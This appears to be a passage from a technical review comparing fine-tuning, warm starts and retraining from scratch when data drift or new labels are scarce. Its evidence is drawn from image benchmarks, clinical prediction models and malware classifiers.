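
A second explanation concerns the size of the weights. Many modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, so that multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the output nearly unchanged. If the weights double in such a network, the gradient halves, and a change of any given size is also half as large relative to the weights. One step of gradient descent then has a quarter of its former effect. The effective learning rate is therefore

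η / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the overall size of the weights. If they grow during the first phase, the network enters the second with smaller effective steps, which may be too small to replace the features it has learned.

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, tested a remedy based on this idea. They rescaled the weights to their original size during training, raised the learning rate when the new data arrived, and then lowered it again. They trained networks for 70 epochs on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10, then for another 70 on the whole dataset. With this remedy, the networks reached the same final accuracy whichever share they started with. The learning-rate cycle alone worked less well.

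The two explanations are compatible. Multiplying the weights by λ = 0.6 makes the loss on memorised images large again, and in a normalised network it also raises the effective learning rate by a factor of 1/0.36, or about 2.8. Neither experiment separates the two effects.

### Does standard training remove the gap?

*Revisiting Warm-Start Training* (2025) criticises the earlier work for leaving out standard techniques such as augmentation. With these techniques included, its experiments showed no loss of generalisation from warm starts. The finding covers networks trained from scratch, fine-tuned pretrained models, and foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for many uses.

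Shin and colleagues' results are the most useful for understanding the disagreement because they tested both kinds of training. They divided each dataset into 50 parts, added one part at a time, and trained on everything received so far. The plain version had no augmentation, penalty on large weights, or learning-rate schedule. The standard version had all three, and its learning rate was reset to a high value whenever new data arrived. The table gives the final accuracy of a ResNet trained with ordinary gradient descent. DASH, their remedy, shrinks each neuron's weights less if they point in the direction that currently reduces the loss.

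| Dataset and training | Cold start | Warm start | Shrink and perturb | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 67.3% | 63.5% | 81.3% | 84.1% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 94.7% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-100, plain | 35.5% | 25.1% | 50.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 76.0% | 74.1% | 73.0% | 74.8% |

Standard training reduced the gap on CIFAR-10 from 3.8 points to 0.4, which is no larger than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100 the gap fell from 10.4 points to 1.9, which is still much too large to be chance. Shin and colleagues suggest that augmentation gives the network more chances to learn features, and that the high learning rate helps it discard what it has memorised.

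Under plain training, the remedies beat even the cold start by a wide margin, but that cold start is a weak baseline, with accuracy 27 points below that of standard training on CIFAR-10. Under standard training, no remedy beat the cold start, and shrink and perturb did worse than starting from the unmodified old weights. The standard settings had been tuned for cold starts, which may put the other methods at a small disadvantage. Still, a team that already uses augmentation and a schedule has little reason to expect gains as large as those in the plain experiments.

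The remaining gap on CIFAR-100 also comes from an extreme training history, which starts with 1,000 images, or about ten per class, and continues through 49 more warm starts. A global model trained on a broad pool and updated once is much closer to the cases where Ash and Adams found a small gap.

In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) first trained networks on between 10% and 100% of a dataset, with up to half of the labels replaced by random ones, and then on the complete dataset with correct labels. Smaller first sets and noisier labels each reduced the final accuracy, and the two together reduced it most. In the harshest case (10% of the data and 50% label noise), augmentation nearly closed the gap with networks trained from scratch. The first phase in that case lasted 1,000 epochs, long enough for the networks to memorise many wrong labels.

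The same study distinguishes two meanings of plasticity loss. A network may become unable to fit new training data, or it may fit the data but generalise poorly. The warm-started networks had only the second problem. Four methods designed to keep networks trainable helped them fit the training data faster but did not improve accuracy on unseen images. A falling training loss is therefore not evidence that a warm start has worked, which can only be tested on held-out samples.

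The results suggest that the gap is large after long training on a small or badly labelled first set without augmentation, and small or absent when the first set is broad and the training is standard. The 2025 result is therefore believable for ordinary practice, but the CIFAR-100 figures are evidence against treating it as a general rule.

### Newer ways of resetting the weights

Lee and colleagues propose Hare and Tortoise, a reset method intended to lose less of what the network has learned. It keeps two copies of the network. The Hare trains normally, and after every step the Tortoise's weights move a thousandth of the way towards the Hare's, forming a slow average. Every ten epochs, the Hare restarts from the Tortoise's weights. The averaging smooths out short-lived changes, and the restart can help the Hare leave a poor solution.

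In the test with few images and noisy labels, this method beat networks trained from scratch on both CIFAR datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, the damage was greater and a stronger reset worked better. How strong the reset should be therefore depends on the extent of the damage, which a team does not know beforehand.

Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, try to avoid this tuning problem. A layer's weight matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions, and very uneven factors make later learning harder. FIRE replaces the matrix W with

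W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

which sets all the factors to 1. If a layer stretches one direction by 3 and another by 0.2, both factors become 1, while the directions themselves stay as they were. Of all the matrices with equal factors of 1, this one is closest to the old weights. The calculation adds less than 1% to the training time.

FIRE beat both continued training without a reset and the standard resets on image classification, a small language model and simulated control tasks. An ordinary warm start can therefore leave room for improvement, but these results don't show that it was worse than a cold start. Han and colleagues assume that the old data remain available, so the network can relearn anything useful that the reset removes.

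### When the new samples are few

In the original experiment, the added images doubled the dataset and came from the same distribution as the earlier ones. A team whose fraud filter has drifted may have only 200 newly labeled payments and no access to the old ones. Its alternative to fine-tuning is then to train a model from scratch on those 200 payments, rather than on the old and new data combined.

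Ash and Adams also tested their view that warm starts still help when new data are scarce. They trained a ResNet on one dataset, then continued training it on varying fractions of another. When the fraction was small, the warm start often worked better than training from scratch on the same data. As the fraction grew, training from scratch frequently became better. For some dissimilar pairs of datasets, it was better at every size. The point at which training from scratch becomes better depends on both the model and the data, and Ash and Adams found no easy way to predict it.

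The memorisation model of Shin and colleagues leads to the same distinction. Suppose a feature occurs in 5% of images and a network again needs 50 examples to learn it. An old dataset of 2,000 images contains 100 examples, so the global model has learned the feature. A set of 200 new samples contains only 10, so a cold start on those alone memorises the samples instead of learning the feature. As long as the distribution stays the same, fine-tuning in this model cannot do worse than retraining on the smaller new set, but it can do worse than pooled retraining. Drift weakens this argument to the extent that the old features are no longer useful.

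The remedies are riskier here than in the original setting. In another experiment, Shin and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 in successive parts of 1,000 images, discarding each part after use. Accuracy fell sharply whenever they shrank the weights. DASH recovered quickly and ended with higher accuracy than the plain warm start, but shrink and perturb ended with lower accuracy because what its uniform shrinking removed was hard to relearn from so few images at a time.

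Shrinking the weights only once may do less harm. In the experiment with two datasets, Ash and Adams did this with λ = 0.3, and the resulting model performed at least as well as the better of the warm and cold starts. A single shrink is worth trying if there are enough held-out samples to judge the result, but the evidence is too mixed to make it a default. A high learning rate carries a similar risk, since it can erase the old features that make fine-tuning worthwhile when labels are scarce.

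The warning from Ash and Adams applies most directly to a team that keeps all its data, adds a large batch every month and always continues from last month's weights. Such a team should occasionally train a model from scratch on the full dataset, with augmentation and a schedule where they suit the data, and compare it with the current model on recent held-out samples. Even then, the model trained from scratch may not do better. In malware detection, where the data keep drifting, warm starts have performed better.

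## How much does fine-tuning gain over retraining when new data are few?

Ji and colleagues measured this most directly, using the same 4,000 new images for fine-tuning and both kinds of retraining. Fine-tuning was 4 to 12 percentage points more accurate than retraining on the new data alone. Reusing the old model also tends to work better in medical studies, but the gains vary much more between datasets, and in some of them the old model did about as well without any update.

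### Image sequences with 4,000 new samples

The benchmark contains five artificial image sequences, each with four periods of 6,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 4,000 images. Every period adds a change to the one before. Some changes affect only the images, such as slight noise, a 30-degree rotation or a red tint. A label swap renames the classes, so planes become "trucks" and cats become "frogs". In one sequence, the objects within each class change. For example, the vehicle class starts with bicycles and motorcycles and ends with pick-up trucks, buses and trains.

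Ji and colleagues also used Portraits, a real dataset of American yearbook photographs, to classify students as male or female. The old data are about 31,700 photographs from the 1930s to the 1990s. The new samples are about 2,760 photographs from 2000 to 2013, and the test set is the same size.

The table gives the accuracy in the last period, averaged over 12 networks. The oracle is a network trained from scratch on 20,000 images, all from the last period, so it shows the accuracy that five times as many new labels would give.

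| Changes, in order | New-data-only retraining | Pooled retraining | Fine-tuning | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, label swap, rotation | 54% | 51% | 58% | 66% |
| Rotation, noise, label swap | 54% | 19% | 61% | 66% |
| Rotation in a direction that depends on the class, three times | 59% | 57% | 63% | 72% |
| Red tint, three times | 55% | 65% | 67% | 68% |
| New kinds of object in each class, three times | 40% | 48% | 51% | 55% |
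| Portraits | 82% | 86% | 89% | – |

In the two sequences that end with a rotation, fine-tuning achieved about a third of the improvement that the extra 16,000 new labels would have brought. After the red tints, it achieved over 90% of that improvement. The tint changes only one of the three colour channels, so most of what a network learns from the older images still applies.

Ji and colleagues also varied how far the old images were from the new ones by spreading the same 16,000 old images over one to seven earlier rotations. They trained one standard network, an 18-layer ResNet. With one earlier rotation, fine-tuning reached 62%, compared with 55% for new-data-only retraining. With seven, it reached 57%, compared with 53%. Pooled retraining fell from 62% to 54%, losing more of its advantage over new-data-only retraining than fine-tuning did.

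Across the five artificial sequences and 12 networks, fine-tuning beat retraining on only the new data in 55 of 60 pairings, tied in three and lost in two by one point each. The gain depended on the type of network. When new kinds of object appeared, the eight larger networks gained 13 to 22 points from fine-tuning, while the four simplest gained about one point on average.

### Why pooling failed after a label swap

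Pooled retraining was less accurate than fine-tuning on every sequence, although both used the same images. On three of the five artificial sequences, it was also worse than discarding the old data. The most extreme case was 19%, on the sequence that ends with a label swap.

This failure occurs because the pool contains 10,000 images from the second and third periods that look almost exactly like those of the last period but carry the old labels. Only 4,000 similar images carry the new ones. Nothing in an image indicates which set of labels applies, so the network mostly learns the more common old labels, which are now wrong. Fine-tuning uses only the new labels in its final phase and can overwrite the old rule. Training the last layer first and then the whole network did better still, at 64%, because the features remain useful when labels are swapped.

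Monitoring the inputs would not have revealed the problem. Ji and colleagues measured the distance between each period's images and those of the previous period, scaled so that 1.00 means they differ no more than two samples from the same period ordinarily would. The distance was 1.00 for both the second and third periods.

When the swap came earlier and a rotation followed, pooled retraining reached 51%. The new images looked different from the old ones, which may have let a network apply the right labels to each. The larger networks did best, with pooled residual networks reaching 55% to 58%, slightly more than the same networks trained on new data alone. Ji and colleagues suggest that large networks may recognise which period an image comes from and adjust their predictions accordingly, but they did not test this.

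### One update or one for every period?

A team with several periods of old data can train a model on all of them together and then fine-tune it on the newest samples. It can also train on the oldest period and fine-tune on each later one in turn, which accounts for the order in which the data changed.

The order made little difference. In four of the five artificial sequences, the two methods were within a point of each other. In the fifth, which had new kinds of object, updating period by period led by 53% to 51%. That lead came entirely from the four simplest networks, which improved by nine points on average, while the other eight lost about two.

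Portraits seems to be an exception, with 94% for period-by-period updating and 89% for a single fine-tuning run. About half of this gap comes from the largest of the 12 networks, which scored 51% after the single run, about chance for two classes. Without it, the averages are about 95% and 92%. Training the last layer before the rest reached 93%, even though this method ignores the order of the old periods. The result therefore points more to an unstable training run than to a general benefit from following the sequence.

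The Portraits results also show how much the choice of network matters. One convolutional network trained only on the new photographs reached 95%, and no fine-tuned network did better. In the artificial sequences, however, the best fine-tuned network beat the best network trained only on new data by 6 to 14 points.

### Using the order of old data before new labels arrive

The Wild-Time benchmark also includes a method called fine-tuning, but Yao and colleagues trained those models on the old periods in order and tested them on later years without giving them any labels from those years. The results show whether training on the most recent old data last improves accuracy on later data, but not how well new samples restore a drifted model's accuracy.

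Whether training in order did better than training on all old periods together (joint training) depended on the task. When the model had to assign research papers to subject categories from their titles, training in order reached 50.3%, compared with 45.9% for joint training. On satellite images, it reached 44.3%, compared with 54.1%. In predicting deaths in hospital, its AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.73, but the joint training results had a standard deviation of 0.09 across three runs. The differences on the other three tasks were under three points. Yao and colleagues suggest that training in order helps when drift is gradual, because the final model is then biased towards the latest old periods.

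In another test, they added labelled examples from the later years to the training data. Performance rose on five of the six tasks, including from 70% to 78% on news headlines. These gains may be overstated, because the test set contained all examples from the later years and could have overlapped with the training set.

Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, calculate how much weight each past period should get. They treat drift as the sum of many small random changes and choose the weights β that minimise

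D(β) + Σ βₖ² rₖ

D(β) measures the expected distance between the weighted mixture of past periods and the next period. rₖ is the sampling noise in period k, which grows as the number of samples falls. If noise dominates, it is best to pool all past periods, but if drift dominates, the weights should either concentrate on the latest period or decline exponentially with age, depending on how the changes persist.

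For two past periods, the formula can be solved by hand. Let φ be the correlation between neighbouring periods and φ² the correlation between periods two steps apart, with the drift variance set to 1. The best weight for the latest period is then

(1 − φ² + r_old) / (2(1 − φ) + r_new + r_old)

With φ = 0.8 and a noise of 0.1 in both periods, the best compromise gives the latest period 77% of the weight. If that period has only a tenth as many samples, its noise rises to 1 and its best weight falls to 31%. Pooling would give it 9%, its share of the samples, while retraining on the new data alone would give it 100%.

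Jeong and colleagues tested such weights on the yearbook photographs by refitting the last layer of models from Wild-Time, again without labels from the later years. Accuracy rose for 10 of 11 models. The model trained on all old periods together improved from 80.9% to 84.0%, but the one trained on them in order improved only from 81.9% to 82.2%, a gain well within the variation between runs. In forecasts of stock market volatility, their estimated weights beat both pooling and using only the last ten weeks, but did no better than ordinary exponential weights.

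### How the gain changes with the amount of new data

None of these experiments varied the number of new labels. Yang, Carlon and colleagues (2026) did in *Deep learning for freezing of gait assessment using inertial measurement units*, a study of Parkinson's disease. Freezing of gait is a sudden inability to step forward despite intending to walk. Their classifier uses signals from motion sensors on the body to label each moment as freezing or not, which experts otherwise do by reviewing video frame by frame.

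The old model was trained on data from 85 patients at KU Leuven in Belgium. The new data came from six other groups of patients, who performed different walking tasks and often wore fewer sensors, and different experts labelled their recordings. The shift is therefore between sites rather than over time. The same fine-tuning can be used for both, but the differences here may be larger than those a single clinic would see from one year to the next.

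Yang and colleagues measured agreement between the model and experts with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when they agree perfectly. For the percentage of time a patient spent frozen, agreement was 0.886 at KU Leuven and averaged 0.562 in the other groups. They then fine-tuned the model on 10 to 360 minutes of labelled recordings from each group and trained models from scratch on the same recordings. They considered agreement to have levelled off once more data raised it by no more than 0.01.

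| Measure | Fine-tuning levels off | Agreement there | Cold start levels off | Agreement there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of time frozen | 50 minutes | 0.732 | 90 minutes | 0.708 |
| Number of freezing episodes | 50 minutes | 0.623 | 270 minutes | 0.528 |

Taken at face value, fine-tuning needed between a fifth and a little over half as much data as the cold start and still ended slightly ahead. However, the final difference in time frozen is only 0.024, while the standard deviation across the six groups is 0.14 for fine-tuning and 0.20 for the cold start. The difference is too small to show that fine-tuning can reach better performance.

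The results for each group at 50 minutes show the uncertainty better. The table shows agreement on the percentage of time frozen.

| Group | Old model, unchanged | Fine-tuning | Cold start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 0.616 | 0.847 | 0.932 |
| Mobilise-D | 0.426 | 0.478 | 0.337 |
| Federal University of ABC | 0.417 | 0.625 | 0.676 |
| Radboud | 0.481 | 0.761 | 0.444 |
| Twente | 0.610 | 0.838 | 0.961 |
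| Xuanwu | 0.824 | 0.845 | 0.522 |
| Mean | 0.562 | 0.732 | 0.645 |

Fine-tuning improved on the unchanged model in all six groups but beat the cold start in only three. Its average lead was 0.087, with a standard error of about 0.083, so the true average could easily be zero. The evidence is stronger for the number of episodes, where fine-tuning was ahead in five of the six groups, by 0.22 on average with a standard error of about 0.08.

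Two differences in the data may explain the three losses. In the Twente and Federal University groups, patients wore one sensor instead of five, and Yang and colleagues filled the missing signals with zeros, so most of the old model's inputs were empty. The Stanford experts appear to have counted long stretches of shuffling as freezing, which the KU Leuven experts did not, so similar signals would have received different labels. Three groups are too few to establish either explanation.

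The later parts of the curves are less certain because some groups ran out of recordings, Stanford after 60 minutes and three more by 150. Yang and colleagues carried each group's last value forward, so only Radboud and Twente could still change the average at 270 minutes. The results for small datasets are also less certain because the cold start received less training on them. It ran for 50 epochs with one recording per step, so ten one-minute recordings gave it 500 steps, while every fine-tuning run had 3,000.

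Most of the benefit of fine-tuning came from removing false alarms. At Radboud, for example, the old model had mistaken deliberate stops for freezing. In recordings without freezing, the unchanged model raised an average of 1.69 false alarms, and fine-tuning on 50 minutes of new data reduced this to 0.55. In recordings with freezing, fine-tuning slightly lowered the F1 score, which combines missed moments and false alarms, from 0.390 to 0.366. Deleting all false alarms from the recordings without freezing, as a human reviewer might, raised agreement at Radboud to 0.893, more than fine-tuning did.

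### When the old model is hard to beat

When one class is rare, the number of samples can be a poor measure of how much a model can learn from a dataset. In *Adaptation of a fair individualized polysocial risk score for hospitalization risk prediction*, Gou, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapted a model built for patients with diabetes to 17,857 adults in general care. The model estimates the risk of a hospital stay within a year from social circumstances such as housing and food insecurity. They fine-tuned it on 0%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 70% of the new patients. Only 4.2% of the new patients were hospitalized, so a 10% sample has nearly 1,800 people but only about 75 who were hospitalized.

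The best fine-tuned model reached an AUC of 0.671. The test set contains about 225 people who went to hospital, which gives the AUC a standard error of roughly 0.02, so small differences between one amount of new data and the next could be due to chance. All the runs in this design start from the old model, so they measure the benefit of adding new data but can't be used to compare fine-tuning with training from scratch.

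Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, compared an old model with retraining as data drifted over time. They used boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in patients at the University of Kansas Medical Center. The old model was trained on data from 2010 and 2011. For each year from 2012 to 2017, the researchers trained a new model on between 25% and 100% of that year's training data.

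When trained on 25% of a year's data, about 3,300 to 4,100 patients, the new model was worse than the unchanged old one at predicting any kidney injury from 2012 to 2014. From 2015 on it was better, because the old model had become less accurate. When trained on all of a year's data, the new model was better in every year. Whether the new model did better therefore depended on both the age of the old model and the number of new samples.

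For the most severe injuries, 25% of a year's data contained only about 35 to 50 cases. With so few, the new model did clearly worse than the old one in the first three years and roughly equalled it later. Even a full year's data gave it no clear advantage. The number of cases doesn't fully explain this, because for moderate and severe injuries together, 25% of the data still contained only about 70 to 95 cases, yet the new model beat the old one in every year except 2012. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to larger drift in that task.

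Their own method combines both models. It first updates the old model by training it further on the new data, which is a warm start for trees. It then feeds the probabilities from this updated model and from the new one into a logistic regression:

log-odds = c₀ + c₁·p_updated + c₂·p_new

The new data determine the three numbers c, so the combination can rely mostly on the old model if it still works and mostly on the new one otherwise. The combination beat both the unchanged old model and the new model in every year and at every sample size. With 25% of the data, its AUC for any kidney injury was on average 0.02 above the old model's and 0.03 above the new model's.

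The size of the gain at larger samples is less certain. With all of a year's data, the reported average gains are 0.02 over the unchanged model and 0.04 over the new one. This would make the unchanged model better than the new one, which contradicts the finding that the new one did better every year. Zhang and colleagues compared the combination only with the unchanged and new models, so their results do not separate the benefit of the warm start from the benefit of averaging two models.

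An old model can also predict reasonably well on data from a new source without any new labels. In their paper on *Flexynesis*, a toolkit for analysing molecular data on cancer, Uyar, Savchyn and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 1,051 cancer cell lines from one database to predict how strongly they respond to two drugs. On 1,075 cell lines from another database, its predictions had correlations of 0.60 and 0.61 with the measured responses. In such a case, the old model already works moderately well unchanged, so comparing fine-tuning only with retraining would leave out an important alternative.

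### Recalibrating, refitting or blending with few events

Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023) studied the same choice in clinical models with far fewer weights. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* compares three ways to update a model that predicts the risk of an event, such as death, over time. Recalibration changed only the baseline risk, which applies to everyone. Refitting estimated all the weights from the new data alone. Bayesian updating, the closest of the three to fine-tuning, combined the old weights with the new data.

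The Bayesian update treats each old weight as an estimate with a known uncertainty. For a single weight, it gives approximately

w = (ξ·w_old/s_old² + w_new/s_new²) / (ξ/s_old² + 1/s_new²)

where w_new is the estimate from the new data alone, s_old and s_new are the standard errors, and ξ is a "forgetting factor" that reduces the influence of the old estimate. Tanner and colleagues set it to 0.9. Suppose the old weight is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.1, and the new data suggest 0.4 with a standard error of 0.2. The updated weight is then 0.71. With 16 times as much new data, the second standard error falls to 0.05 and the updated weight to 0.47. Fine-tuning with well-chosen early stopping makes a similar compromise, but the Bayesian update sets it separately for each weight.

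Tanner and colleagues first tested the updates on simulated patients. When nothing had changed, every update made the predicted risks slightly less accurate than leaving the model alone. When only the overall event rate changed, recalibration was enough, since all three updates corrected the predicted risks and none was noticeably better at ranking patients.

The differences were larger when a new treatment appeared and the new data were scarce. In one simulation, 3,000 new patients joined each quarter and were followed for one to three months. At an event rate of 5% a year, this yields only about 25 events. The treatment went first to older people and to the 5% of patients with another illness. Too few patients had some combinations of illness, treatment and event, so the model could be refitted in only 5% of the simulated datasets at the first attempt, 25% at the second and 32% at the third.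 When refitting failed, Tanner and colleagues kept the previous model.

By the last quarter, the model under the refitting strategy predicted roughly twice as many events as occurred. Recalibration, which could not take the treatment into account, predicted about 20% too many. The Bayesian update was off by about 2% and ranked patients best. In a simpler simulation without the additional illness, refitting was usually possible, and it predicted risks as accurately as the Bayesian update did.

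No single method was as clearly best on the real data. Tanner and colleagues used the records of one million people in the United Kingdom to predict deaths from COVID-19. They updated the model on one three-month period and tested it on the next. The table shows the calibration intercept, which is roughly the logarithm of the ratio of actual to predicted deaths and is ideally 0.

| Updated on | Tested on | No update | Recalibration | Refitting | Bayesian update |
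|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2020 | August–October 2020 | −2.12 | −0.79 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| August–October 2020 | November 2020–January 2021 | 0.56 | 3.16 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| November 2020–January 2021 | February–April 2021 | −0.49 | −0.66 | −1.10 | −1.12 |

The value of 3.16 means that about 24 times as many people died as the recalibrated model predicted. Its baseline risk was based on data from August to October, before the winter wave. Refitting and Bayesian updating did well in the same period, partly because they could include a new input, the local rate of infection. In the last period, however, both predicted about three times as many deaths as occurred, and the original model did best. New samples improve a model only if it will be used in a period similar to the one they came from, and this applies equally to fine-tuning.

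The first Bayesian update also ranked patients poorly. Its C-index, the chance that a model correctly orders two patients by survival, was 0.76, compared with 0.92 for the unchanged model. Tanner and colleagues attribute this mainly to the old weights not fitting the new model well, because the original model made no assumption about how the baseline risk changes over time, while the Bayesian one assumed that it was constant. After the next update the C-index was 0.92, but the unchanged model reached 0.94 on the same data.

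## What happens when the data keep drifting, as in malware detection and content moderation?

Malware authors and abusive commenters change what they write once filters block it, so an updated classifier soon becomes outdated again. Teams in these fields routinely update their classifiers, usually with few new labels each time. In the main experiments on Android malware, continuing from the old weights gave slightly better results than retraining from scratch, but a better network design made a larger difference.

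### Monthly updates of a malware detector

In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a classifier on one year of apps. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months of use.

Chen and colleagues' main dataset covers 2012 to 2018, and about 10% of the apps are malicious. They train the first classifier on the 30,533 apps from 2012. Each month, the system picks a fixed number of new apps (50, 100, 200 or 400) for analysts to label, adds them to the training set, updates the classifier and tests it on the next month's apps. The experiments use antivirus verdicts collected later in place of analysts' labels. A second dataset covers 2019 to 2021. For both datasets, they chose the training settings using the six months after the first training year and scored the classifiers only on later months.

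Without updates, a classifier missed 38% of the malware on average over the seven years. With 200 labels a month, the best earlier method missed 14%, and Chen and colleagues' system missed 9%.

They compare two ways of updating a neural network, both of which train on old and new apps together. The cold start trains a new network from scratch. The warm start continues training last month's network, using 1% or 5% of the original learning rate.

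### Why the warm start was ahead

Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage of the warm start to the small number of new samples. After the first month with 200 labels, the new apps make up only 0.65% of the training set, so they have little influence in a cold start. In a warm start, their larger losses let them dominate the update.

Suppose the network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.1% for a typical old app and 50% for a typical new one. The gradient for each app equals this probability, so the 200 new apps contribute 200 × 0.5 = 100 to the total, and the 30,533 old apps contribute about 31. New apps account for 77% of the total, although this share shrinks as the network learns them.

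Ash and Adams saw the same imbalance in image networks, where the warm start did worse. Their new images resembled the old ones, so there was no reason to give the new ones extra weight. When the data drift, the newest apps are usually the most similar to next month's, so giving them more influence can help.

The measured advantage is small. The table shows the F1 score in percent wherever Chen and colleagues report both a cold and a warm start of the same kind of network. "Uncertainty" means the system sends analysts the apps with the least certain classifications. CADE, an earlier method, picks the apps least similar to any known malware family or to the benign apps.

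| Dataset and selection | Start | 50 labels | 100 labels | 200 labels | 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2018, uncertainty | Cold | 83.8 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 89.3 |
| 2012–2018, uncertainty | Warm | 84.9 | 88.0 | 88.5 | 89.2 |
| 2012–2018, CADE | Cold | 86.4 | 88.4 | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| 2012–2018, CADE | Warm | 86.3 | 87.2 | 90.0 | 90.6 |
| 2019–2021, uncertainty | Cold | 59.5 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 73.7 |
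| 2019–2021, uncertainty | Warm | 62.8 | 64.0 | 70.0 | 75.5 |
| 2019–2021, CADE | Cold | 67.2 | 61.2 | 67.7 | 77.9 |
| 2019–2021, CADE | Warm | 67.5 | 70.9 | 71.2 | 68.0 |

The warm start scored higher in 11 of the 16 pairs, and its average lead across all 16 was 0.9 points. With CADE on the newer dataset, it led by almost 10 points at 100 labels and trailed by almost 10 at 400. The cold start's score in the same test fell by 6 points when the number of labels rose from 50 to 100, which suggests that chance affects these results a good deal. Chen and colleagues give no measure of the variation between runs. Each network also selects its own apps for labelling, so the two in each pair are trained on partly different labelled apps.

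A much simpler model, a linear classifier retrained from scratch every month, did about as well as the plain warm-started network. Both used uncertainty selection, and the linear classifier had the higher F1 score in five of the eight combinations of dataset and label budget. The warm start therefore brought the network roughly up to the level of a linear model, and the larger improvements had other sources.

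### Choosing which samples to label

Selecting apps by the classifier's uncertainty works poorly when the classifier is confidently wrong, as it can be about a new malware family that looks harmless. Chen and colleagues try to avoid this problem by changing both the classifier and how it selects apps.

Their classifier first turns each app into a point with 128 coordinates. Training pulls apps from the same malware family as close together as possible. It keeps apps from different malware families within a distance m, does the same for benign apps, and pushes malicious and benign apps at least 2m apart. A new malware family should then land closer to other malware than to benign apps. An earlier training method treated two malware families as no more alike than malware and benign apps, and with it, half the samples of one new family landed in or near the benign region.

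To decide whether an app needs a label, the system assumes that its own prediction is correct and checks whether the app's position agrees. It finds the nearest labelled apps and adds two averages:

- max(0, d − m) over neighbours with the predicted label
- max(0, 2m − d) over neighbours with the opposite label

Here d is the distance to the neighbour. Suppose m is 1 and the classifier labels an app benign. If its benign neighbours are 0.5 away and its malicious neighbours 0.6 away, the first average is 0 and the second is 1.4. If all its neighbours are benign and close, both are 0. The full score also includes the ordinary classification loss, again calculated with the predicted label. The apps with the highest scores go to the analysts.

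The results with 200 labels a month on the older dataset separate these changes from the warm start:

| Classifier and selection | Start | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, uncertainty | Cold | 87.0 |
| Plain network, uncertainty | Warm | 88.5 |
| New classifier, uncertainty | Warm | 91.5 |
| New classifier, new selection | Warm | 92.7 |

The warm start accounts for 1.6 of the 5.7 points gained, the new classifier for 2.9 and the new selection for 1.3. The new classifier is also a larger network, which may explain part of its gain. Chen and colleagues don't report results for the complete system with a cold start, so it is unknown how much the warm start matters there.

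Which samples are selected for labelling can matter much more in a particular month than on average. In June 2014, the new system and the linear classifier both missed every sample of a ransomware family called Mecor, which made up almost half of the malware that the new system missed. The new system selected some Mecor samples for labelling, and its F1 score recovered from 0.83 to 0.94 in July. The linear classifier, which selected apps by uncertainty, selected no Mecor samples, and its score stayed low for the rest of the year.

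Over the whole period, the new system needed 50 labels a month to reach an average F1 score of 89%, while the best earlier method needed 400.

### Adapting to new malware with very few labels

Experiments on Windows malware are closer to fine-tuning in the narrow sense. Li, Iyengar and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection*, also compare a "cold start" with a "warm start", but they use the terms differently from Chen and colleagues. Their cold start retrains the network on new data only, while their warm start trains it on old malware and then continues on the new samples alone.

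One malware study used a Microsoft dataset with nine malware families and treated each of the three largest in turn as new. The networks were trained on between 20 and 500 labelled programs from the new family and from benign software. With the same number of labels, fine-tuning was more accurate than retraining on the new data alone, and one fine-tuned network reached 91% accuracy with 20 labels.

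Li and colleagues' method did better still, reaching over 98% accuracy with 20 labels. It trains two networks on old and new samples together. One is trained to detect whether a sample comes from before or after the drift. The other computes the features and is trained to make this impossible, while keeping enough information to separate malware from benign programs. This makes the classifier less likely to rely on signs found only in old malware, such as the instructions that reserve storage in compressed programs. Unlike fine-tuning, the method needs the old samples during the update.

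The 91% partly reflects an easy test, because malware from different families in this dataset is often very similar. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with the samples regrouped into more distinct clusters, the same fine-tuned network's accuracy fell by up to 5.8 points. Another fine-tuned network lost 0.9 points on average, and their own method lost 0.5. Even these clusters overlapped a great deal, scoring −0.04 on a standard measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1, compared with −0.11 for the original families. It is therefore still uncertain how well old weights transfer to truly unfamiliar malware.

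In a malware test reported in 2024, Li and colleagues trained a model on samples from March to May, updated it with a few labels from July and tested it on samples from August, then updated it again for September. The method matched the accuracy of ordinary supervised training while using a fifth as many labels.

*FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) describes a system that can respond to a new malware family without changing any weights. The system sorts Windows malware into families rather than separating it from benign software. A network trained on eight families turns each program into 32 numbers, so that members of a family lie close together. If a program is too far from every known group, the system sets it aside. Once at least ten of these programs form a group, the system uses their average position as the prototype for a new family. It then assigns later programs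 to the nearest prototype or known group.

On eight unseen families, introduced one at a time, this reached an average F1 score of 0.85. After at least 100 samples of a new family had accumulated, Guldemir and colleagues retrained the network on these and the original data, and the average rose to 0.94. The benefit varied widely:

| New family | New prototype only | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
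| vobfus | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| onlinegames | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| hupigon | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| virut | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Vobfus often installs malware from two other families, fareit and zbot, which were in the training data. The original network placed vobfus samples among those of fareit and zbot, and flagged only 20% of the vobfus samples as new. A better prototype cannot solve this, because the network's features do not separate vobfus from the other two families.

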